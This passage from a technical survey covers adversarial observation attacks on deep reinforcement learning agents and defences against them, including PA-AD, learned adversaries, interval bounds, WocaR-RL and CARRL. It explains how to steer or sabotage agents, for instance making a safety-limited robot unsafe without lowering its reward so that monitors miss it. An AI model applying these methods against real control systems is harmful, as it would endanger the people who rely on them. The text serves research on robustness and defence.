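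Russo and Proutiere compared one-step attacks with the optimal attack on a 6 by 6 grid, where the agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. A one-step attack aimed at the worst action did less damage than the optimal attack, which they could calculate exactly because the grid has only 36 cells. For a larger problem, the attacker has to approximate W or find another way to account for later steps.

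### Planning towards a chosen state

The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues plans a sequence of actions that leads to a target screen. Its prediction model learns from recorded video and needs no information about the victim, but computing the perturbations requires the victim's weights.

To choose a target, Lin and colleagues saved the game, took random actions and recorded the screen they reached. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack, so every target had already been reached at least once from the same starting point. They tried targets from 1 to 120 steps away, starting at ten different points in each game, and counted an attempt as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target in L2 distance.

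For targets within 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The exceptions were Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

The experiment measured how well the attack could steer the victim, not how much harm it could do, because the targets were random. Some targets may have resembled screens the victim would have reached anyway, and Lin and colleagues give no success rate for an undisturbed victim. Distance between screens is also a rough measure. In Pong, the ball takes up only a few pixels, so a screen where it has just passed the paddle can be very close to one where the paddle is about to hit it.

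An attacker who wants to lower the return also has to know which state to aim for. In the two-step example, the enchanting attack could lead the victim to the second state, but the attacker would have to know in advance that this state is dangerous.

### Imposing a whole policy

The attacker can avoid planning during the attack by making the victim imitate a second policy already trained for the whole episode. Experiments by Hussenot and colleagues show how much control this can give the attacker.

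The attacks perturbed only the newest frame and not the three older ones in the victim's memory, because an attacker positioned between the game and the agent can't change frames it has already delivered. On pixels that run from 0 to 255, a budget of about 0.2 was usually enough for an untargeted attack to reduce a trained agent to the level of random play. Making a DQN follow Rainbow's policy well enough to come close to its average score on Space Invaders required a budget of about 1.5, roughly seven times as large. The best scores came when more than 95% of the victim's actions matched Rainbow's.

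Hussenot and colleagues then attacked an untrained DQN with random weights. The network reached Rainbow's score with a budget of 5 on Space Invaders and 10 on HERO, another Atari game. Since the network had no skill of its own, the skill must have come entirely from the perturbations.

Computing a new perturbation at every step may take too long in a real attack, so Hussenot and colleagues also prepared one fixed mask for each action, using 25 episodes played by the victim and 25 by Rainbow. During the game, the attacker only has to run Rainbow and add the mask for its chosen action to the frame. More than 95% of the DQN's actions still matched Rainbow's. The masks are visible, and one for Space Invaders changes some pixels by up to 75 out of 255, but Hussenot and colleagues argue that the masks would not affect how a person plays.

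The attacker first needs a policy that produces the desired behaviour. Bai and colleagues obtain one from human comparisons. They report that their attack, RAT, steers victims more precisely than earlier methods. They also use RAT to train more resistant agents, in two variants, RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR.

### Imitating a policy that loses on purpose

If the aim is a low return, the attacker can train the second policy to lose. This is the two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues. In the first stage, the attacker plays the game itself, with the rewards reversed, until it has a policy π⁻ that earns as little as possible. In the second stage, it solves a targeted problem at each step:

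minimise over ŝ in B(s) the divergence KL( π(·|ŝ), π⁻(·|s) )

The victim sees the false observation, while the losing policy, π⁻, sees the true state. In the two-step example, π⁻ would choose R and then the action worth −10, because its training accounts for both steps. Qiaoben and colleagues use the term "optimistic" assumption for treating the losing policy's Q-values as an estimate of the Q-values under attack.

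On Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues trained each losing policy π⁻ for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for each victim DQN. They trained five losing policies and reported results for the one with the median return.

The table shows the average scores of DQNs attacked under an L2 budget. Each attack used ten steps of PGD, and each average covers five episodes. Deterministic MAD lowers the probability of the preferred action, as Huang and colleagues' attack did. The critic attack is guided by Q-values.

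| Game | No attack | Deterministic MAD | Critic attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 9,402 | 210 | 158 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 172 | 96 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 211 | 150 | 7 |

On Q*bert, the untargeted attack already removed 98% of the score, so the other attacks could lower it only a little further. The difference between 210 and 158 is also small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation of 206 under the untargeted attack. The score of 14, with a standard deviation of 14, is more clearly separate. Across these games, imitating a losing policy was consistently more effective, but there was hardly any reliable difference between the untargeted attack and the critic attack.

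The two-stage attack's advantage depends on a precise search. With FGSM instead of PGD, it left the Q*bert score at 194, compared with 193 for the critic attack. On BeamRider it was weaker, leaving a score of 308, compared with 134 for the critic attack. Hussenot and colleagues had also found a single gradient step too imprecise to force a chosen action.

The losing policy also has a flaw as a target, because its training assumes that it will control every action. An attacker with a limited budget may fail to force some of them. Suppose that, in the two-step example, the attacker can force the action worth −10 only with probability p, and that the victim otherwise takes the +2. Letting the victim choose R then gives an expected return of

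−10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p

This is below −1 only if p is greater than 1/4. If p is smaller, forcing L is the better attack, provided the attacker can force L reliably. The losing policy still chooses R because its training included no failed perturbations.

Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper limit on the return under their attack, but the limit is informative only if the imitation is nearly perfect. One of its terms is

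2γC √(β₀/2) / (1 − γ)²

where β₀ is the largest divergence between the victim and the losing policy in any state, and C is the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, of the victim's perturbed choice over the losing policy's normal play. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of only 0.02 in one state makes this term 1,980 times C. The proof therefore says little about an attack that sometimes fails to force its target, and the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

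### Learning from repeated attacks

An attacker can account for its own failures by training under the same budget it will have during the attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a second neural network, the adversary, this way. Earlier work on state-adversarial decision processes, led by Zhang and Chen in 2020, had shown that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary decision problem.

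At each step, the adversary receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. The algorithm clips the perturbation to the budget and adds it to the observation, and the victim acts on the result. The adversary then receives the negative of the victim's reward. After many steps, PPO adjusts the adversary's weights to increase its total reward. If the adversary can't force the −10 in the two-step example, letting the victim choose R will lead to a return of +2, and the adversary can learn to force L instead.

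The adversary doesn't need gradients through the victim, because it is trained with the victim as part of the environment. But it must observe the victim and the rewards over many episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also show that later attacks can endanger a policy that doesn't use a neural network. In a small grid, the agent stored its policy in a table with an exact entry for every cell, and would normally reach its goal. The adversary could move the agent's apparent position by one cell. By planning these false positions over the whole route, the adversary made the agent run into a trap again and again.

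The strongest earlier attacks on the simulated four-legged robot Ant brought it almost to a standstill and left it with a small positive return. A learned adversary that looked ahead made it walk backwards and reduced the robot's return from 5,687 to −872. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when naming this attack because a trained network only approximates the best adversary. They report the lowest return from a range of training settings, which gives their method more attempts than attacks with no training settings to choose.

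Q-values can still help in training an adversary. Russo and Proutiere trained theirs with DDPG, which tries random variations of its current attack. In some trials, they added a push towards the action that the victim considers worst. They set its strength by the gap between the victim's highest and lowest action probabilities, the same quantity that Lin and colleagues use to time attacks. On mountain car, the average return was −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack, −163 under an adversary trained with random exploration, and −174 under one trained with the added push. The standard deviations were 30 or more for all three attacks, so the benefit of the push is less certain than the benefit of learning.

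They used the push only some of the time because an adversary that always followed it would minimise the value of the unperturbed policy. The adversary uses the one-step ranking as a guide to which perturbations to try, then decides which ones to keep based on the returns under attack.

### Choosing actions instead of pixels

Learned adversaries are hard to train on images. For an Atari victim, the adversary has to output a change to thousands of pixels at every step and learn from the score which changes were useful. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, trained such adversaries against DQNs and found that they had almost no effect in several games. The Pong score fell only from 21 to 20, and the Freeway score stayed at 34.

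Russo and Proutiere had avoided the problem in Pong by describing each screen with four numbers, which gave the height of each paddle and the ball's two coordinates. Their adversary could move one object by one pixel. After 500 training games, the adversary had brought the victim's score close to the minimum. But an attacker can use this method only if it knows which features matter and can turn the altered numbers back into an image.

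Sun and colleagues split the attack into two parts, which they call the director and the actor. The whole method is called PA-AD. Against a DQN, it works as follows:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and names a target action.
2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to look for a perturbation that raises the target action as far as possible above the highest of the others.
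3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it.

The director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all possible changes to an image. It doesn't need to learn how to construct a perturbation, because the actor does that with the same kind of search as any other targeted attack. If the actor can't force the target action, the director still learns from the reward that follows, so it comes to prefer targets that work in practice.

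When the victim samples its actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal attack that uses only these largest shifts. In a single state, if the rest of the attack stays fixed, the expected return is the average of the actions' W-values, weighted by the action probabilities. Moving probability from an action with a high W-value to one with a low W-value keeps lowering this average, so the attacker does best by moving as much as the budget allows.

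They also prove that the best possible director and a perfect actor together produce an optimal attack. Neither is guaranteed in practice, because the director is a trained network and the actor's search is approximate.

The table gives the average scores for DQNs over 1,000 episodes. The L-infinity budgets were very small, between 0.0002 and 0.001 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The untargeted attack comes from Huang and colleagues, and the Q-guided attack comes from Pattanaik and colleagues.

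| Game | No attack | Untargeted | Q-guided | Adversary that outputs pixels | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

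The Q-guided attack did less damage than the untargeted one in six of the seven games. Road Runner was the exception, although results there varied widely between episodes. The victims were DQNs, so the attacker had real Q-values, which makes this comparison stronger evidence against relying on one-step Q-values than a comparison on policies without a Q-network would be.

The comparison with PA-AD doesn't show how much of the Q-guided attack's weakness comes from ignoring later attacks. The attack may have chosen actions that do less harm over the episode, or it may have chosen harmful ones but had too small a perturbation budget to force them. PA-AD has an advantage in both respects because its director learns from the rewards over a whole episode and from the actor's failures. Restricting the director to one-step rewards, or testing an attacker that could force any action, would help separate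 the two effects.

PA-AD also exposed weaknesses in policies that seemed robust. Zhang and colleagues had trained an Ant policy to withstand learned adversaries. When Sun and colleagues tested it, its return was 3,765 under such an adversary but only 220 under PA-AD with the same budget. A high return under one attack therefore doesn't show how well the policy will do under a stronger one.

### The critic in the PPO experiments

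The robot experiments by Qiaoben and colleagues seem to give even stronger evidence against Q-guided attacks. Qiaoben's team attacked PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues had released with their 2021 paper, and each average covers 50 episodes. Stochastic MAD is the untargeted attack based on the KL divergence.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Stochastic MAD | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
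|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 5,071 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 2,090 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 4,131 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 5,584 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

On Ant, the critic attack reduced the return by 13%, while stochastic MAD reduced it by 72%. But PPO normally trains a critic that estimates only state values, and Qiaoben and colleagues don't say which critic they used. They followed the set-up of a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who say only that their critic attack is based on Pattanaik and colleagues' method.

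Both papers most likely used the state-value critic. Zhang and colleagues had used it against PPO in their 2020 paper, where the attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d. The attack also did less damage than random noise in the 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the return was 3,424 under the critic attack and 3,007 under random noise. Sun and colleagues left the Q-guided attack out of their PPO experiments because it requires a Q-network.

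If this reading is right, the critic column shows what happens when an attack minimises the wrong quantity, and it is not evidence about real Q-values. Results for the Robust Sarsa attack, which trains a Q-function for the finished policy, support this view. In the experiments of Qiaoben and colleagues, it lowered the return on Ant to 413, compared with 1,648 under stochastic MAD. It also did more damage than stochastic MAD on HalfCheetah, but less on Hopper and Walker2d. An attack that uses real Q-values can therefore do more damage to a PPO policy than an untargeted attack, but it doesn't always.

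The two-stage attack and the learned adversary, which take the whole episode into account, did better still, producing the two lowest returns on all four robots. It is less clear which of them is stronger. On Ant, Qiaoben and colleagues measured a return of −841 for their two-stage attack and −493 for the learned adversary, but Zhang and colleagues had reported −872 for the learned adversary on what appears to be the same policy, with the same budget. Sun and colleagues reported −2,580 for PA-AD on Ant, but their PA-AD result on HalfCheetah, −356, was not as low as the learned adversary's −660. The result of a learned attack depends on how well its training went, so a method that is optimal in theory can do worse than another in a particular test.

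### Harms that a low return does not measure

A learned adversary can pursue any goal its designer can express as a reward. Russo and Proutiere mention an attacker that drives a system into certain bad states, makes its output oscillate, or is rewarded for the energy the victim uses. A machine that wastes energy may still complete its task and earn a normal return.

The difference between low return and harm is clearest in safe reinforcement learning, where a policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate cost, such as the expected number of collisions, below a limit. Liu and colleagues (2022) studied one attack that maximises the cost and another that maximises the reward. They found that the maximum-reward attack could also make the victim unsafe.

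Consider a delivery robot that makes one decision and has a cost limit of 1:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 5 | 0.5 |
| Drive fast | 9 | 4 |
| Swerve off the path | 1 | 10 |

Without interference, the robot drives slowly, because this earns the most reward within the cost limit. An attacker who targets the action with the lowest reward makes it stop, which delays the delivery but endangers nobody. The maximum-reward attack makes it drive fast, which raises its reward from 5 to 9 and its cost to four times the limit. The maximum-cost attack makes it swerve, which is more dangerous but also reduces the reward to 1. An operator who monitors only the reward would notice the swerving robot but might think the speeding one had improved.

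Suppose the victim was trained to maximize its return within a safety limit, and it has learned the best policy that respects that limit. Any policy with a higher return must break the limit, so an attack that raises the victim's return also makes it unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that such an attack is hard to notice because the reward stays high.

The argument holds only if the victim is close to the best safe policy, because a poorly trained robot could earn more reward without taking any risks. The attack must also raise the actual return, not just the return that a critic predicts. Where there is no safety limit, a higher return can be harmless, as when Hussenot and colleagues steered a DQN to play more like Rainbow.

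Cost estimates can also leave out later attacks. Suppose the delivery robot can take a wide road or a narrow bridge. A critic trained on normal driving may predict a low cost for the bridge because the robot usually crosses it carefully. A one-step maximum-cost attack would then be unlikely to send the robot there, even though a second perturbation on the bridge could make it drive over the edge. The attacker would need the expected cost under continued attack to find the most dangerous route. This expected cost has the same recursion as W, but with costs in place of rewards and a maximum in place of the minimum.

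## Which wrong actions a bounded perturbation can reach

An attack aimed at the worst action fails if no perturbation within the budget makes the victim take that action. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the set of actions that an attacker can cause in state s:

A_adv(s) = every action a for which some ŝ in B(s) gives π(ŝ) = a

An action is reachable if some perturbation within the bound makes the victim choose it. The victim's preferred action is always reachable, because the attacker can leave the observation unchanged. For a single decision, the best target is the reachable action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

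Finding a perturbation that makes the policy choose an action proves that the action is reachable. A failed PGD search doesn't prove that the action is unreachable, because PGD may have missed a perturbation that works. Proving that an action is unreachable requires ruling out every observation within the budget. There are far too many to try one by one, but bounds on the Q-values can rule them all out at once.

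### Interval bound propagation

Under an L-infinity budget, the allowed observations form a box around the true one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes this box through the network layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper bound on every number a layer computes.

Most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs. The sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the upper end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the lower end. The sum is smallest when these are reversed. Many networks apply a ReLU between these layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying the ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The intervals at the last layer bound the Q-values.

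These intervals can be wider than the true ranges, because IBP treats the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently. Suppose x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, two neurons both compute x + 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP gives each neuron the interval [0.5, 1.5] and therefore gives the difference the interval [−1, 1].

The intervals can also grow from layer to layer. If a layer has 512 inputs that each vary by ±0.1, and its weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, IBP gives each output a range of ±2.56. After several such layers, the bounds may be too wide to exclude any action.

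### A test for each action

Liang and colleagues use the bounds to test which actions remain possible. Write Q_l(a) for the lower bound on an action's Q-value and Q_u(a) for the upper bound. Action a stays possible if

Q_u(a) > Q_l(a′) for every other action a′

If the bounds are sound, meaning that the Q-values never fall outside them, this test excludes no reachable action except in exact ties. Suppose some perturbation makes the victim take a. At the perturbed observation, the Q-value of a is at least as high as that of any other action a′. Q_u(a) is at least the Q-value of a, and Q_l(a′) is at most the Q-value of a′, so a passes.

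In the earlier three-action example, the Q-values were Q_A = 1, Q_B = 0.9 + x₁ and Q_C = −x₁ + 6x₂, with both inputs at 0 in the true state. The test gives these results:

| Action | Value in the true state | Bounds at ε = 0.12 | Possible at 0.12? | Bounds at ε = 0.15 | Possible at 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | [1, 1] | Yes | [1, 1] | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | [0.78, 1.02] | Yes | [0.75, 1.05] | Yes |
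| C | 0.0 | [−0.84, 0.84] | No | [−1.05, 1.05] | Yes |

At ε = 0.12, C's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so no perturbation can make the victim take C, and the worst possible action is B. At ε = 0.15, C's upper bound of 1.05 exceeds the lower bounds of A and B, so the bounds no longer rule out C, and the earlier attack showed that it is reachable.

The intervals in this example are exact because the network is a single layer of weighted sums. Even so, the test can admit an unreachable action, because it may compare Q-values from different observations. Suppose we add an action D with Q_D = 0.41 + 5x₁. At ε = 0.12, its interval is [−0.19, 1.01], and D passes the test because 1.01 is above the lower bounds of A, B and C. But Q_D reaches 1.01 only when x₁ is 0.12, where Q_B is 1.02, and Q_B is also higher than Q_D everywhere else in the box. Under the test, the worst action the attacker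 can cause is therefore D, with a Q-value of 0.41 in the true state, when it is actually B, with a Q-value of 0.9. A bound on Q_D − Q_B would exclude D, because this difference is never above −0.01.

Before searching for a perturbation, an attacker could discard the actions that the test excludes, then try the rest in order of increasing Q-value. If the search succeeds on the first one, no perturbation within the budget can lead to an action with a lower Q-value at that decision.

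### Worst-case values without a trained attacker

Liang and colleagues built the test for a defence, WocaR-RL, which trains policies to do well under attack. It estimates W(s,a), the expected return after action a if the strongest attack continues. When a policy takes one action with certainty, choosing the most harmful observation amounts to choosing the most harmful reachable action, so the recursion for W becomes

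W(s,a) = expected value of r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of W(s′,a′)

For an Atari game, the minimum now covers at most 18 actions instead of every allowed image. For a robot with continuous actions, the bounds give a range for each joint's force, and WocaR-RL uses 50 steps of gradient descent to search these ranges for the worst combination. It learns W from the same transitions that the agent collects for ordinary training, so it needs no trained attacker and no extra play.

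IBP gives WocaR-RL a set that may include unreachable actions, so the resulting value is a lower bound on W. In the two-step example from the previous section, L ends the episode with −1, while R leads to a choice between +2 and −10. If the attacker can't force the action worth −10, R is worth +2 even under attack. But if the bounds fail to exclude that action, the estimate for R is −10, and an agent that relies on this estimate will take L and get −1 instead of +2.

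On two simulated robots, Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the trend of the actual returns under PA-AD, the learned attack that splits the work between a director and an actor. The estimates and returns were on different scales because training normalised the rewards.

WocaR-RL also penalises the policy when its output changes within the budget, which makes the reachable set smaller. The penalty is larger in states where the highest and lowest Q-values are far apart, the same gap that attackers use to time their perturbations. A smaller reachable set may not be enough if the remaining wrong actions are disastrous. Liang and colleagues give the example of an agent that can walk home close to a bomb, where even a slight deviation can be fatal, or well away from it. The agent learns from the estimates of W to take the safer route.

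### What robust training leaves for the attacker

Liang and colleagues compared DQNs trained in four ways, using a perturbation budget of 3/255. SA-DQN, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, penalises changes in the network's output caused by perturbations within the budget. RADIAL-DQN uses a training loss based on bounds on the network's output. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. The PGD attack used ten untargeted steps, and the FGSM attack was that of Huang and colleagues.

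| Game | Training | No attack | PGD | FGSM | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ordinary DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
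| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

An attack can lower the score only if it can reach an action other than the preferred one in some state. In BankHeist, PA-AD cut the score of SA-DQN by 61%, RADIAL-DQN by 57% and WocaR-DQN by 38%, so training had left harmful actions reachable in some states. PGD hardly affected RADIAL-DQN's score in the same game, so an untargeted attack can fail even when harmful actions are reachable. One step of FGSM did more damage to the robust BankHeist agents than ten steps of PGD, and Liang and colleagues found that 50 steps of PGD did no more damage than ten.

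The experiments did not include a count of the reachable actions or an attack aimed at the action with the lowest Q-value. The scores therefore show that robust training reduces the damage an attacker can do, but not which actions the attacker can no longer make the policy choose.

They also trained robot policies with PPO. For each robot and training method, they trained 100 attackers for each type of learned attack and reported the lowest return. This table gives the lowest average return under any of the attacks they tried, which included learned ones:

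| Robot | Budget | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, lowest | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 160 | 3,616 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 804 | 4,156 | 2,722 |

On HalfCheetah without an attack, this protection left WocaR-PPO with a return 15% lower than the ordinary policy's. The PPO version of Zhang and colleagues' method had a return of 3,632, almost 50% lower than the ordinary policy's. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO scored higher than the ordinary policy even without an attack.

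### Choosing the action with the best lower bound

A defender can also apply bounds to an already trained DQN. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) does this with a method called CARRL. The agent sees only a perturbed observation ŝ, but if the perturbation is within the budget ε, the true state must lie within ε of ŝ. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over the box of states within ε of ŝ, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

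In the three-action example, the perturbed observation (−0.15, +0.15) makes an ordinary DQN take C. CARRL, with its own ε set to 0.15, considers values of x₁ from −0.3 to 0 and values of x₂ from 0 to 0.3. The lower bounds are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.0 for C, so CARRL still chooses A. No other perturbation within the budget changes this choice, because B's lower bound never exceeds 0.9 and C's never exceeds 0.

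In a later version of their work, Everett and colleagues also bound how far the chosen action's Q-value can fall below the best Q-value in the true state. The limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen action. Here C has the highest upper bound, 2.1, and the chosen action, A, has a lower bound of 1.0, so the limit is 2.1 − 1.0 = 1.1. The actual loss is zero, because A is the best action in the true state.

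CARRL uses Fast-Lin, which gives tighter bounds than plain IBP. When a ReLU's input has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, Fast-Lin encloses the function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). Each Q-value then has a lower bound that is a single weighted sum of the original inputs. This sum accounts for inputs that several neurons share, so Fast-Lin gives the correct difference of 0 for the two identical neurons above.

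CARRL finds the lowest value of this sum over an L-infinity box by taking the sum's value at the observation and subtracting ε times the total of the absolute weights. For C, this gives 1.05 − 0.15 · (1 + 6) = 0. The calculation takes little time. On the cart-pole task, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds with the bounds and 0.24 milliseconds without them.

### How much performance CARRL recovers

In cart-pole, the agent can balance the pole for at most 200 steps. When Lütjens and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.25 to each input, the DQN's average fell from 199 steps to 141. CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. When Everett and colleagues used FGSM to push the agent toward the worst action, with perturbations of up to 0.075, the return fell from 200 to 105. CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200.

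Both papers also tested the robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. It chose among 11 changes of heading and received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. The attacker could shift the obstacle's apparent position by up to 0.23 metres. As CARRL's ε increased, the number of collisions fell. In the 2019 experiments, the average reward rose until ε was about 0.1, then dropped sharply because the robot moved away from the obstacle and never reached the goal.

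The attacker in these experiments assumed that the victim followed the ordinary DQN rule. An attacker who knew about CARRL could look for observations where the action with the best lower bound is a poor choice. CARRL may therefore protect less well against such an attacker than the recovered returns suggest.

Liang and colleagues also object that methods of this kind bound ordinary Q-values, which ignore later attacks. In the two-step example, CARRL would choose R if the bounds were tight, which would be a mistake if the attacker could force the action worth −10 at the next step. CARRL would also defend the next decision, but its choice of R doesn't depend on whether that defence will succeed.

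### The price of caution

CARRL can lower the return even when nobody attacks and the bounds are exact. Suppose the observation (0, 0.25) is correct. C is then the best action, with a Q-value of 1.5. But with ε = 0.15, C's lower bound is 0.45, so CARRL takes A and gives up 0.5.

Loose bounds can make the choice worse if they are looser for some actions than for others. At the perturbed observation (−0.15, +0.15), if A's lower bound were 0.5 instead of 1.0, CARRL would switch to B, whose lower bound is 0.6. If every bound were too low by the same amount, the choice would stay the same.

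Fast-Lin's bounds become looser as the box grows. Its lower line for a ReLU can fall below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The line falls to −0.5 when the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, and to −1 when the input lies between −2 and 2. For one action in the obstacle task, Everett and colleagues sampled the possible states in a large box. The lowest Q-value they found was 0.3, while Fast-Lin's lower bound was 0.16.

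The looseness of Fast-Lin's bounds hardly mattered at small ε. Everett and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a slower method that gives tighter bounds, and CARRL chose the same action with either method in more than 99% of steps when ε was below 0.1.

They also tested CARRL on Pong, where the attacker moved the ball's image down by up to seven pixels. CARRL could run the DQN on every possible ball position and find the exact lowest Q-value. The return still fell once CARRL allowed for a much larger shift than the attacker used. Because the Q-values were exact, loose bounds can't explain this drop, so it must come from preparing for states that the agent was not in.

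Lütjens and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the robot's behaviour at large ε. The box may contain states that are far from the DQN's training data and for which its Q-values are inaccurate. Even with accurate Q-values, a robot may stop or flee if every action could lead to a collision from some state in the box.

### Adjusting the attack to the state

Robust training also needs a suitable perturbation budget, because the agent learns little about resisting attacks if they are too weak, and the task may become impossible if they are too strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a large perturbation in open terrain, but the same perturbation may make the bridge impossible to cross. If there is no other route, the agent can't learn to reach its goal.

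Their method sets the strength of the attack separately in each state. It requires the attack to leave a return of at least

worst + α · (normal − worst)

within reach of a policy adapted to the attack. Here "normal" is the best return without an attack, "worst" is the best return under the strongest allowed attack, and α lies between 0 and 1. If these returns are 100 and 20, an α of 0.6 requires the attack to leave at least 68 achievable.

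In the three-action example, suppose the largest budget is 0.15 and the DQN's weights stay fixed. The DQN's action is worth 1.0 without an attack and 0 under the strongest attack, so with α = 0.6 the action chosen under attack must be worth at least 0.6. The attacker can use a budget of up to 1/7, which at worst makes the DQN choose B and lowers the value by 0.1. Any larger budget makes C reachable, and C is worth 0, which is below the limit.

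A deep policy's best achievable returns are unknown, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the policy as a reference. They train a critic to predict the copy's return from each state at different attack strengths. At each step, the method:

1. takes the direction of the perturbation from an ordinary attack, such as one that follows the critic's Q-value downhill;
2. predicts the return for 40 possible strengths, each 75% of the one before;
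3. finds the largest strength that keeps the predicted return above the limit;
4. draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value but occasionally above it.

The random draws give the critic experience of many strengths, including some that break the limit.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, training an already trained policy for another 30 million steps under attack. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well against attacks of about that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Training with random strengths protected against a wider range. Policies trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 kept high returns across the range, and α = 0.6 worked best, with higher returns under attack than fixed or random strengths and less loss of normal return. The paper reports the results as curves averaged over three training runs per setting. The main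 comparison used the same gradient attack for training and testing, so it provides little evidence about a learned attacker such as PA-AD.

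## When Q-values are wrong or the attacker cannot see them

A Q-guided attack forces the action the victim ranks lowest, but the victim only uses the top of its ranking. To play well, a DQN only has to give the best action the highest Q-value. Suppose four actions are worth 10, 8, 3 and 0, and the network estimates them at 10, −1, 3 and 0. The network still picks the best action, but an attacker who trusts the ranking will force the second action, which is worth 8, instead of the fourth, which is worth 0.

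### Why bad actions get poor estimates

Each training update is based on one action, the one the agent took. In the update rule that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give for Q-learning, the weights change by

α · ( target − Q(s,a) ) · ∇Q(s,a)

where a is the action taken, α is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Suppose a game has 18 actions and the agent acts at random on 10% of its steps. In a given state, it takes its preferred action about 90.6% of the time and each of the others about 0.56% of the time, so the preferred action gets about 160 times as many updates as any other. The actions share most of the network's weights, so updates for the preferred action also shift the other Q-values, but without any reward from those actions to correct them.

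Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. If the network rates a poor action above the best one, the agent takes it, receives little reward and lowers the estimate. But the agent rarely takes a decent action that is rated far too low, so that error can persist. The lowest-ranked action may therefore be harmful, or it may be one the agent has hardly tried.

### Overestimation

The best-known error in Q-values is overestimation caused by the maximum in the training target. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network estimates them at 11 and 9, the estimates are right on average, but their maximum is 1 too high.

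Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value V, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate is then at least

V + √( C / (m − 1) )

Errors from any source can make Q-values too high. Thrun and Schwartz, cited by van Hasselt and colleagues, showed that when errors are spread uniformly between −ε and ε, the training target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 0.59 for 4 actions and 0.89 for 18. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also attributes overestimation to the accumulation of approximation errors and the coupling between the value function and the policy.

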